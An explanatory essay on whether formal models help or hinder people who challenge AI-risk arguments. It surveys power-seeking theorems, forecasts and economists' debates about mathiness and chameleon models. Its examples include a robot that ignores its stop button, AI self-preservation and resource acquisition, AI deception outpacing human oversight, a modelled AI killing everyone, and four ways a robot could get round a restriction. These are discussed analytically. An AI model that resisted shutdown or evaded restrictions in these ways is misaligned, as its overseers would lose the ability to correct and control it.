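# How formal models shape who can challenge arguments about AI risk

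## What a formal model is and how models entered arguments about AI risk

A formal model is a description in mathematics or computer code from which conclusions follow by calculation or proof. Economists and climate scientists have long relied on such models. Since the late 2000s, some people who argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have relied on them too. They have offered theorems about ideal decision-makers, chains of multiplied probabilities, simulations of technical progress, and calculations that weigh a small chance of disaster against the cost of preventing it. The disaster is usually existential, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. People disagree about whether the mathematics helps or hinders those who doubt the conclusion.

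### Three claims inside one argument

Anyone who argues from a model to a conclusion about the world makes three claims. The first, the derivation, is that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and this is the only claim a proof settles. The second, the bridge premise, is that what holds in the model also holds for the real systems under discussion. The third, relevance, is that the result, if true, should change a decision someone has to make.

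An invented example shows how much these can differ. A warehouse robot moves one box a minute and scores a point for each. A button on its side signals it to halt for ten minutes. We assume the robot always takes the action that brings the most points over the next hour. Halting leaves 50 minutes of work and brings 50 points, while carrying on brings 60, so the robot carries on, whoever presses the button. Given the assumption, this proof is correct and needs only one subtraction.

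The actual warehouse robot may not work the way the model assumes. If the engineers wired the button straight to the motor's power supply, pressing it stops the robot whatever its score. If the software follows a fixed list of instructions and never adds up points, the list determines what the robot does. The subtraction is correct in both cases, but checking it again wouldn't show how the robot was built. Even if the robot does ignore the button, a manager with a master switch by the door might still buy it, so the result may not be relevant to that decision.

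Critics of the robot model could challenge its parameters, its structural assumptions or its idealisations. A parameter is a number that the modeller feeds in, such as the ten-minute length of the halt. If the halt lasted only one minute, the robot would still carry on, by 60 points to 59, so disputing the length would not help a critic. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, such as the rule that only boxes score points. If the robot also lost 15 points for ignoring the button, carrying on would bring 45 points, less than the 50 for halting, and the conclusion would reverse. An idealisation is a simplification that the modeller knows to be false of the real thing. The model leaves out the fact that real robots drop boxes, which does no harm here, but leaving out the possibility that the robot miscalculates its best action might do a good deal of harm.

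### Expected utility

Much of the formal work on AI risk uses a model of a decision-maker from economics. The agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, based on how much it values that outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut with a 90% chance of a delivery worth 100 and a 10% chance of a jam worth nothing. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which is higher than the 80 it would certainly get from a slow route. If a jam would also wreck the stock, giving that outcome a utility of −200, the expected utility of the shortcut falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70, and the slow route is better.

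Why suppose that an agent chooses this way? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which it must. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
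- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A after the same chance of some third lottery enters both.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks strictly between A and C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some set of utilities, though it need not calculate anything.

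Mathematicians settled this derivation long ago, and a computer can now check it. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes the theorem out for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Li calls completeness an idealisation, since people sometimes find two options hard to compare, and mentions experimental evidence against independence. Lean cannot test whether a person or a machine satisfies either axiom.

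An error in Li's paper shows the gap more clearly. The continuity axiom, as printed, also covers the case where B is as good as A. It then requires some mixture of A and the worse option C to be better than A, which contradicts the independence axiom. Only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy the printed axioms, so the machine-checked theorem doesn't apply to any agent that has preferences. The usual wording avoids this problem by requiring B to be strictly between A and C.

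### Markov decision processes

Expected utility scores a single choice. For an agent that acts repeatedly, researchers often use a Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions move it between states and it collects a reward in each. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

The robot's possible states can be drawn as three circles labelled Working, Charging and Off. Arrows run both ways between Working and Charging, and one arrow runs from each of them to Off. Every circle also has an arrow looping back to itself, so the robot can stay where it is. The loop is the only arrow that leaves Off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call such a state terminal and note that modellers often represent shutdown this way.

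A reward function gives every state a number, such as 1 for Working and 0 for the other two. A policy is a rule that names an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. The modeller also picks a discount rate, which shrinks later rewards. At a rate of 0.9, each step's reward counts nine tenths as much as the one before. A robot that stays in Working forever then collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. One that starts in Working and goes straight to Off collects 1, so the optimal policy is to keep working.

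If the diagram stays the same and the reward function changes only to give Off a reward of 2, going straight there is worth 1 + 18 = 19, and the optimal policy is to shut down at once. The battery in this diagram also never runs down, so under the original rewards a robot that starts in Working never charges. That idealisation would make the model badly misleading for estimating how many chargers to buy.

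### From prose to proofs to simulations

The modern argument began in ordinary language. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless designers counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't win games while it is off, so by its own values it has reason to resist being switched off.

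Prose arguments about AI risk already drew on economics. Omohundro argued that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, or others could exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms. The claim that capable agents will come to satisfy them, known as the coherence argument, needs a separate defence.

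In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher at Oxford, stated the general idea as the "instrumental convergence" thesis: agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. He credited Omohundro and used no formal model. The thesis refers to "a wide range of final goals" but does not define a measure over that range.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which was already circulating in 2015, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) called the existing arguments "purely philosophical" and set out to support them with theorems. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their model divides a universe into regions and lets an agent use resources from one region in another. They proved that an agent with no preferences about a region will still exploit it,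 as long as it recovers at least the resources it uses and what it gains brings about something better elsewhere. They described the mathematics as easy. They also stated the bridge premise themselves, writing that Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

Turner and colleagues moved the argument into Markov decision processes and presented the work at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. Their bridge premise is that optimal policies are a "reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that policies learned in complex settings are rarely optimal, but expected the main conclusions to carry over. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees instead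 of an endless Markov process, and argues that the predictive value of such results depends on whether agents will have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a growing number of theorists turned to proofs because informal arguments had left opponents unconvinced. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly bear this out, since they wrote that their model was not meant to surprise anyone. They used it to state precisely a conclusion they already found plausible, which is a respectable use of mathematics but different from discovery.

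Meanwhile, other researchers were estimating the risk and its timing. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, released a computer model of when somebody could afford the computing power to train an AI system with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Its median estimate was about 2050. Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability and arrived at roughly 5%, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on models of utility maximisation, so rejecting von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is not enough to refute the argument.

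In April 2025, AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, brought simulation to wide notice. Its *Timelines Forecast* uses public code to simulate when AI will outperform human programmers at AI research. Both this forecast and Cotra's have since become outdated. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how Cotra's model underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power. In December 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters added a notice that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original forecast had.

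### What an objection costs

Disputing a derivation requires knowing mathematics. Even Thorstad, in a paper against Turner and colleagues' argument, left out one of their corollaries because discussing it would have made the paper much harder to follow. Software such as Lean makes proofs easier to check, but a person still has to read the axioms.

Disputing a bridge premise takes knowledge of AI systems, but sometimes no mathematics. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects in plain words that no physical system can fully maximise utility, because the computation is intractable. Real systems are at best "pseudo-agents", which may pursue a goal in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to advance it. The objection challenges an assumption central to several theorems. It leaves open how closely real systems will approach the ideal, and an outsider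 to the field would be less able than Grace to judge that. Even Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, admitted to not knowing what kind of entity current training methods most naturally produce, and suggested that somebody else might.

Challenging a model's parameters takes time and access to its code and data. Cotra's report came with a public notebook and a template spreadsheet. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put different inputs into the spreadsheet, threw out one component of the model and got a median of about 2055. This kind of objection takes little work once the critic has read the draft, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at over 200 pages with appendices. A structural objection can take far more work, because a critic who can't express it in the spreadsheet may have to build another model.

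Challengers also need standing, meaning a chance of being heard. Shah was an insider who had co-written the power-seeking theorems with Turner. Cotra announced the report on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, and asked for feedback from "this community". In a notice on the report, Open Philanthropy also asked people not to spread it by posting key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. This was a sensible precaution for an unfinished draft, but it favoured objectors who already read the forum.

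Standing matters most in disputes about relevance, because those take place wherever people make the decision. Thorstad points to the international AI summit that Britain's prime minister convened in 2023 and to SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. People who have never heard of a Markov decision process can still reasonably ask what probability of disaster would justify the rules they would live under.

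People disagree about whether putting an argument about AI risk in formal terms makes it easier to challenge. One view is that it does, because modellers have to write down their assumptions where critics can find them. Another is that models hide the premises that matter, because critics and defenders argue over proofs and numbers and leave the bridge premise unexamined. A more sociological view is that formal models determine whose objections count, because people without the mathematics, the code or the credentials are ignored, however good their point.

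## The view that models open an argument to challenge

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained to Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk that people who fear AI will destroy humanity had been writing about it for some 20 years, and "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The quote comes from *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post with two excerpts from the conversation.

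Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change. In both cases, anyone can look at the models and decide whether they like them, and researchers then test the models against data. Cowen wanted the same for AI: "Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those." Cowen was asking both to inspect the assumptions and to test the results, and a model can allow either without the other.

*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reposts the episode's description, in which Cowen argues that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. People asked to accept new government powers can reasonably want to know what the case for those powers assumes.

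### Why an economist asks for a model

Economists have had to defend their use of mathematics for well over a century, and their defence explains why Cowen treats a model as a requirement for entering a debate. *Two Cheers for Formalism* (1998), by the trade economist Paul Krugman, is one of the best-known versions. It rebuts a popular 1990s story about globalisation, in which companies move huge amounts of capital to low-wage countries. Wages there stay low, so those countries sell far more to the rich world than they buy from it, and workers in the rich world are hurt by both the loss of capital and the trade deficit.

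The two halves can't both be true, though each sounds plausible, because a country's current account (roughly, its exports minus its imports) and its capital account (roughly, the investment coming in minus the investment going out) must add up to zero. If foreigners invest a net $10 billion in a country, it has to run a current-account deficit of $10 billion. Krugman also noted that 20 of the 25 "emerging market" economies listed in *The Economist* had current-account deficits, and that pay in newly industrialising Asia had risen from 8% of the American level in 1975 to 32% in 1995.

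The equation revealed a contradiction that was hidden in the prose. This case was unusually easy because the accounting rule is true of every country by definition, so it needs no bridge premise. Nobody has found a similar rule connecting an AI system's goals to human extinction.

Krugman's other example is closer to the AI case, because the argument was coherent all along and economists still stopped paying attention to it. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that poor countries can get stuck in poverty. A big modern shoe factory would lose money by itself, but it could make money if many other industries modernised at the same time, because their better-paid workers would buy its shoes. Economists call this the Big Push. The argument depends on economies of scale, which tend to produce large firms with power over prices, and in the 1950s nobody knew how to put such firms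 into a model of a whole economy.

In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Krugman writes that some leading development economists, among them Albert Hirschman, then gave up on formal models and wrote vivid prose instead. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, their ideas seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally published a model of the Big Push, which Krugman condensed to three pages.

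Suppose, using invented numbers, that each industry has 100 workers. A worker using traditional methods makes one unit, which sells for 1, and traditional producers will undercut anyone who charges more. A modern factory needs 20 workers before it makes anything, plus half a worker for each unit, and it has to pay each worker 1.5 instead of 1. A factory that modernises alone still sells 100 units, but it pays its 70 workers 105 and loses 5, so nobody wants to go first. If every industry modernises, each one makes 160 units with its 100 workers, pays them 150 and earns a profit of 10, and the higher incomes are enough to buy the extra goods.

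If the modern wage is 1.4, a lone factory makes a profit of 2, so the country modernises without any help. If it is 1.7, factories lose money even when they all modernise together. The trap exists only when the wage is between about 1.43 and 1.6. Krugman counts this sensitivity to the assumptions among the model's lessons. The Big Push sounded certain in prose, but the model shows that it might be true depending on wages, which someone should measure.

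Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist who often criticises the profession, defends models in a similar way. *Why we use Maths in Economics* (2007), a blog post, quotes his story about a lecture at Princeton by Arthur Lewis, who won the Nobel prize for work on development. Lewis used no mathematics, but afterwards a young professor wrote the talk out on the board as three equations in three unknowns. Rodrik concludes that someone like Lewis may be able to do without the mathematics, but the rest of the profession needs it "to make sure that we think straight".

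The story also suggests how a junior economist could correct a senior one. If the talk had yielded only two independent equations, it would not have determined all three unknowns, and anyone in the room who counted them could have pointed that out. Krugman's *Two Cheers for Formalism* argues that economists should publish their workings so that colleagues and students can look for weak points. A student who finds one may still be ignored. Wright's *The hierarchy in economics and its implications* collects data on the profession and argues that its hierarchy is steeper than in other disciplines, and that this restricts criticism.

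Rodrik also claims that mathematics ends arguments about what an author meant. In a passage from his 2015 book *Economics Rules*, quoted in Turchin's (2017) review *What Economics Models Really Say*, he says that people still debate what Marx, Keynes and Schumpeter "really meant", but that nobody has this trouble with Paul Samuelson or Kenneth Arrow, who wrote their theories as equations. He writes that the content of a mathematical model "is obvious to all who can read it" (Goodreads, *Economics Rules Quotes*), but most of the public can't read one.

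Understanding a model does not settle whether it is right. Rodrik admits in *Second thoughts on economics rules* that economists rarely reject a model, because one that fails in one place may work well in another. His more modest claim, that models "allow agreement on what the disagreement is really about", is easier to believe. Interviewing Rodrik in *Here's why economists should be more humble*, the political scientist Henry Farrell raised an old charge by the economist Deirdre McCloskey, that a modeller can build a model to show almost anything. Rodrik replied that models at least "lay bare the critical assumptions", meaning the ones that would change the conclusion if they were unrealistic.

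Formal models reveal an argument's assumptions to people who see the model. Rodrik concedes that economists in public debates about trade often leave out the caveats, for fear of "providing ammunition to the barbarians". Economists can then inspect the assumptions in seminars, while everyone else hears only the conclusion.

### The replies to Cowen

Cowen's complaint was not literally true. By 2023 Benson-Tilsen and Soares had published their theorems about resources, Turner and colleagues had published theirs about power, and Cotra's forecast had been public for more than two years. People on the forums soon said so, and also cited growth and automation models by Tom Davidson, David Roodman and Robin Hanson. Others pointed out that those models stop at AI transforming the economy and include no deaths. Cowen had asked for a model of how the world is supposed to end.

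One person replying to the post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* built a small simulation. In it, the AI's alignment (how well its aims match what people want) rises at first, then drops quickly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. The builder sent it to Cowen, reported his verdict as "cool, but not actual evidence", and agreed with it. The simulation met one of Cowen's requests because anyone could inspect its assumptions. But the builder had chosen the equations, and the drop in alignment followed from them without any data.

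Someone else replied with Carlsmith's six premises, but doubted that Cowen would like them. A team using the modeling program Analytica offered something similar, a chain of steps in which someone builds a capable AI system, the system turns out to be misaligned, it does damage once released, and nobody can undo the damage. Each step has a probability that depends on the step before, and some of those probabilities can come from other, more technical models.

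A defender of that approach argued that no one has a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon either. Physicists model the bomb, while governments ask experts and run war games to assess the politics, and the defender thought Cowen should accept the same division for AI. A sceptic answered that an economist would want to see the incentives of the AI companies, the regulators and the AI systems themselves, and would regard a survey of experts as something different. A claim about incentives gives critics more to argue with than an estimate of 30%, which they can dispute only by offering another number.

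Rubi Hudson, who works on the theory of AI safety, tried to supply the economist's kind of model. It starts from a textbook economy in which *n* consumers trade *m* goods but produce nothing. Consumer *i* starts with a positive amount *e<sub>ij</sub>* of each good *j*, which has price *p<sub>j</sub>*. Consumers get more utility from more of any good, and they buy the highest-utility bundle they can afford given the value of their starting goods. At equilibrium prices, consumers want exactly the amount of each good that exists.

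Hudson then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it one extra choice before trading begins, called *k*. If *k* = 0, the AI trades like everyone else. If *k* = 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their goods. Its budget is therefore

(1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everybody's goods).

The theorem states that an equilibrium with *k* = 1, in which only the AI survives, always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility. The proof is that an AI that has killed everyone else owns everything, and trade can't give it more than that. If the AI and nine other consumers each start with 10 units of land and 10 of energy, an AI that trades has to leave something for the others, while an AI that kills them ends up with all 100 units of each.

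Hudson admitted that adding *k* felt close to cheating. Agents in ordinary economic models never kill their trading partners, but only because the modeller hasn't given them that option. The model was meant to make sceptics say which assumption they rejected. They might think that an AI could never kill everyone, that its designers would choose a safer utility function, or that systems like today's language models don't maximise utility.

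The model makes objections easier to find, including some not discussed in its prose. It assumes that the AI can kill without using any resources and always succeeds. Since nobody produces anything, a living person is of no use to the AI, and one reader asked for a version in which people make things it wants. Hudson was optimistic about building an AI whose wants can be fully satisfied, which would have no need to kill. The model excludes such an AI because it assumes that every consumer always wants more of every good. A critic can find that assumption in the list and ask what happens without it, which is what Krugman and Rodrik say models are for. Doing so here takes very little mathematics. Cowen's other request, for a test against data, has not been met. Economists have since included extinction in cost-benefit models too, but those weigh the danger against the gains from AI.

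### A model good enough to tell us anything

Perhaps nobody has produced the model Cowen wanted because it can't be built. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a model would need to contain to help anyone find out.

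Their method is easiest to see in their example of a rocket that Alice has pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be wrong about many things and still help them settle whether he is right, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however precisely it describes the engine.

The argument for extinction has four premises, and each of them imposes a condition in the same way.

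| Premise | What the model must contain | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Things people care about, such as "human" or "harm", are not basic parts of the model | One where the agent's two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives the agent reason to take its surroundings apart | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose many parts are inert |
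| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes stand for human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the boat can crash but humanity can't die out |
| Restrictions on a powerful agent fail | At least one way round a restriction | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

For the last row, Kovarik and colleagues list four ways around a restriction, using the example of a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, so the model might include other agents that respond flexibly. It could build a second robot, to which the order doesn't apply, so the model might let the agent copy itself. It could rub out the chalk, if the restriction is part of the world the agent can change. Or it could discover a trick its designers had never thought of, which requires a model that works in ways the designers don't fully know.

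Two further conditions apply to any argument. First, the modeller must have chosen the model mainly because it represents the thing under study reasonably accurately. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of a chess game but a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, to prove results, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal. This is possible in simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker, but not in the real world. A model that fails only this second condition could still be used for experiments.

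Hudson's model is easy to solve because its table includes an action, *k*, labelled "kill everyone". This is very close to the "help" and "harm" example that Kovarik and colleagues give of an uninformative model. Nobody in Hudson's economy has to work out what counts as harm, or how a goal that sounded harmless could lead to it. The model can show that an AI with this option and these wants would kill everyone, but not how an AI would come to have either the option or the wants.

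Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. Experiments may not help either, since they might require building the increasingly powerful AI that people are worried about. Extinction by AI could then be "a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods". Kovarik and colleagues have not proved that no manageable model exists, and they mention that it might be possible to split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model.

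Krugman would probably start with a crude model of one step in the extinction argument. His *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* praises the meteorologist Dave Fultz, who modelled the Earth's weather with a dish-pan of water on a slowly turning turntable, heated around the rim. The pan had no oceans or mountains, yet the water formed steady flows like the trade winds and a fast ribbon like the jet stream, so Fultz learned that those patterns don't depend on mountains. A crude model of one step in the extinction argument could likewise show which details its conclusion doesn't depend on. However, nobody can check such a model against an actual case of human extinction by AI, as Fultz could check his pan against actual weather.

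If the conjecture is right, insisting on a complete model before listening would exclude the argument even if it were sound. Economists have already done something like this. Krugman imagines Rosenstein-Rodan's paper being submitted to a journal after 1960. The referee asks why the firm doesn't build a smaller factory, is told that there are economies of scale, and rejects the paper because nobody knows how to model them. The idea was as coherent then as it was in 1989. Krugman compares the episode to European maps of Africa, which lost real cities and rivers from the interior when mapmakers stopped accepting travellers' reports. He still thinks economists were basically right to insist on models, and that progress may require such losses. The losses are harder to accept when the neglected argument is about a disaster that could happen before anyone has built the model.

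The difficulty of modelling the argument does not support it either. Kovarik and colleagues say that the dynamics might be invisible whether or not the risk is real, so a false argument would be just as hard to model as a true one. Their conditions do justify a narrower demand than Cowen's, for a model of one premise at a time and a statement of which conditions the model fails.

### Cowen on the decline of the economist's model

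In 2026 Cowen published a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism is the habit of analysing a choice by asking what one more unit would add, and it underlies most textbook economics, including the trading economy that Hudson borrowed. The book's last chapter is titled "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?"

*Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a blog post, quotes Cowen's main example. Cowen writes that the engineers who built large language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, yet their models of language and reasoning turned out "much better" than nearly everyone expected. The blogger objects that nobody understands how language models work, so they can hardly count as a way of understanding language, and accuses Cowen of giving up on understanding the world.

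The chapter is about the future of economics, and it doesn't withdraw Cowen's 2023 challenge. In 2025 Cowen was still asking for outside scrutiny, this time peer review of AI 2027. But the chapter weakens one reason for the challenge. Reading a language model's billions of parameters would not show a critic what it assumes the way reading Hudson's list does. People who trust such a model do so because it performs well. An economist who is content with models like that can't also insist that everyone else's assumptions be legible, but can still ask for a test against data, which was always the harder request for arguments about extinction to meet.

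## The view that models hide the premises that matter

Krugman and Rodrik defend models because a critic can read the list of assumptions and attack the weakest. That only helps if the critic notices the assumption that matters. Some economists who build models have argued that their colleagues' mathematics often draws attention away from it. A reader sees a correct proof, trusts it, and comes away believing a claim that the proof doesn't support.

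### Mathiness

In 2015 Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on economic growth, named this complaint "mathiness". *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* describes it as a style that mixes words and symbols, as real theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them.

When Robert Solow wrote about "capital" in 1956, he meant both a particular variable in his equations and the machines and buildings in the national accounts. A 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott has an input called "location". It has no unit of measurement, and they assume that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old, and their equations provide no way to tell.

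Romer at first also counted a loose fit between theory and data as mathiness. After a blogger objected, he agreed in *Valid criticism of things I've written about mathiness* that the definition should have left this out. His remaining, narrower charge is that authors claim more in words than they show in symbols, and anyone who can read both can check whether they do.

### An economy that never runs out of ideas

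Romer's most detailed example is *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014), by Benjamin Moll and Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate who had been Romer's thesis adviser. The paper models an economy in which people split their time between producing goods and looking for better ideas. Everyone has a productivity level, and a searcher who meets someone more productive copies that person's methods and becomes equally productive. This copying is the economy's only source of growth.

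An economy that grows only because people copy better methods from each other should stop growing once everybody has copied the best ones. Lucas and Moll avoid this by assuming that however productive one person is, somebody else is more productive. In their model, the share of people above a very high productivity level *z* shrinks in proportion to *z*<sup>−1/θ</sup>. With their main value, θ = 0.5, raising the level tenfold cuts the share to a hundredth. The long-run growth rate is θ times the average rate at which people meet someone to learn from, so growth of 2% a year requires one meeting per person every 25 years.

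They acknowledge that, taken literally, the assumption means "all knowledge already exists at time 0", so somebody in the Stone Age already knows how to make a mobile phone. For readers who can't accept this, they offer a second version, in which knowledge is limited at the start and new ideas arrive from outside, however rarely. They call the two versions "observationally equivalent", meaning that nobody could use data to tell them apart.

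Romer's objection concerns the rate at which new ideas arrive, β. For any β above zero, growth eventually approaches 2%, but the smaller β is, the longer that takes. An invented formula with the same property is

growth in year *T* = 2% × β*T* / (1 + β*T*).

If β is 0.01, growth in year 300 is 1.5%. If β is 0.0001, growth in year 300 is about 0.06%, and it takes a million years to reach 1.98%. Growth approaches 2% over time for any fixed β, but in any fixed year it approaches zero as β shrinks. In *Appendix*, Romer plots growth in Lucas and Moll's second version and finds the same pattern, with growth in year 300 falling from nearly 2% to nearly zero as β decreases. An economist with three centuries of data could easily tell that economy from the original one.

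Lucas and Moll were more careful in their introduction, where they apply the phrase only to the model's "asymptotic behavior", meaning what it approaches as time runs to infinity. That claim is defensible but of no use to an observer, whose data always cover a finite period. Eight pages later they drop the qualification, which makes the claim false whenever new ideas are rare enough. A reader who skipped the algebra would conclude that the strange assumption was harmless.

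In *Freshwater Feedback Part 1*, Romer recounts conversations with economists who sympathised with Lucas and Moll's paper. They disagreed with him about the word "bounded", which Lucas and Moll use for the version with limited starting knowledge. The bound disappears immediately after the start, and at every later date some people have knowledge above any given level. The sympathisers replied that the word was true at date zero and that anyone who studied the mathematics could work out the rest, so Lucas and Moll owed readers no warning. This is Romer's account of informal conversations, and it doesn't quote Lucas or Moll. If it is accurate, the sympathisers conceded what matters most to an outsider, because only people able to redo the mathematics would learn what the word leaves out.

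Lucas and Moll tried three other accounts of how people learn, and they openly acknowledge in the abstract that two of them changed the results a good deal. They add that nobody can test such assumptions by direct observation.

### Andolfatto's defence of Lucas

Romer also attacked a claim in a 2009 paper by Lucas. Lucas conceded that books, blueprints and machines can hold knowledge, but wrote that adding them to a growth model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false, because economists have models in which the variety or quality of machines keeps rising and growth never stops.

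David Andolfatto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defended Lucas and drew criticism from Romer. Andolfatto (2015) thought the quarrel was over "the use of English, not math", and asked whether everyone could be friends if Lucas had written "does not necessarily". He would have preferred Romer to criticise the model's logic or its ability to explain data. He also suggested that Romer was frustrated because his own ideas hadn't displaced competing ones. Romer did have a stake in the dispute, because in his best-known model firms invest in ideas because they have some power over prices, and the papers he criticised mostly do without that power.

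Romer answers in another post, *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*. He argues that the sentence about books diverts attention from a problem in Lucas's own model, where people also learn only by meeting each other and every possible level of productivity already belongs to someone. One of these people, whom Romer calls Mr. Googolplex, is a googolplex times more productive than the average worker. (A googolplex has far more digits than the universe has atoms.) He meets only a few people a year, so growth stays slow. But if he wrote down what he knows and sent everyone a copy, output would rise by a factor of a googolplex.

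Romer's argument is stronger than Andolfatto's. Andolfatto's small change of wording would have made the sentence true, but it would also have given readers a reason to ask what books would do in Lucas's model. Romer gives no evidence for his claim that Lucas wrote the sentence to hide the problem, but the mismatch matters whatever Lucas's motive was.

Romer made a similar criticism of economists outside Lucas's camp. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman wrote in 2014 that if growth halves and the saving rate stays fixed, the ratio of wealth to income doubles. They meant net saving, which excludes money spent replacing worn-out buildings and machines. In Romer's example, growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, and keeping net saving at 10% requires gross saving to rise from 18% to 25% of income. If gross saving stayed at 18%, the ratio of wealth to gross income would rise by only a third. "A fixed saving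 rate" can therefore mean either of two assumptions, with very different results. Romer reports that Piketty and Zucman rejected the criticism but didn't dispute the standard behind it.

One proof in Lucas's 2009 paper requires a certain fraction to be less than 1, while an equation on the same page makes it greater than 1. Romer excused this as an honest mistake but worried that no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it. He argued that if readers can't tell careful theory from mathiness, they will eventually stop trusting either, and authors will stop doing the extra work that careful theory takes.

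Nobody has measured how common mathiness is. In *Mathiness* (Digitopoly, 2015), the economist Joshua Gans says the question is worth testing and mentions a published theorem whose faulty proof nobody had publicly corrected. *Paul Romer on mathiness* (Noahpinion, 2015) describes macroeconomics as full of mathiness, and hand-waving as a privilege of "famous old guys" in every discipline.

### Chameleon models

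Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, was more concerned with what happens to a model after its author has finished with it. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020), which first circulated in 2014, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have "dubious connections to the real world" but people apply its conclusions to the real economy anyway.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how a chameleon model arises. It starts as a "bookshelf model", whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would dismiss them immediately. Its author may only have wanted to see what followed from them. Other people then shorten "under these assumptions, X" to "the model shows X", and treat X as a fact about the economy. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that all models simplify, or that X should stand until data refute it.

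The model of a warehouse robot that ignores its stop button could become a chameleon. Suppose a campaigner tells a newspaper that a mathematical proof shows robots will resist being halted. An engineer points out that the button on this robot cuts the power. The campaigner answers that the model was only a thought experiment, then repeats the original claim in the next interview. The campaigner gets the authority of a proof without having to defend the premise about how robots work. Thorstad makes a related charge, of premise shifting, against people who use theorems to argue that AI will seek power.

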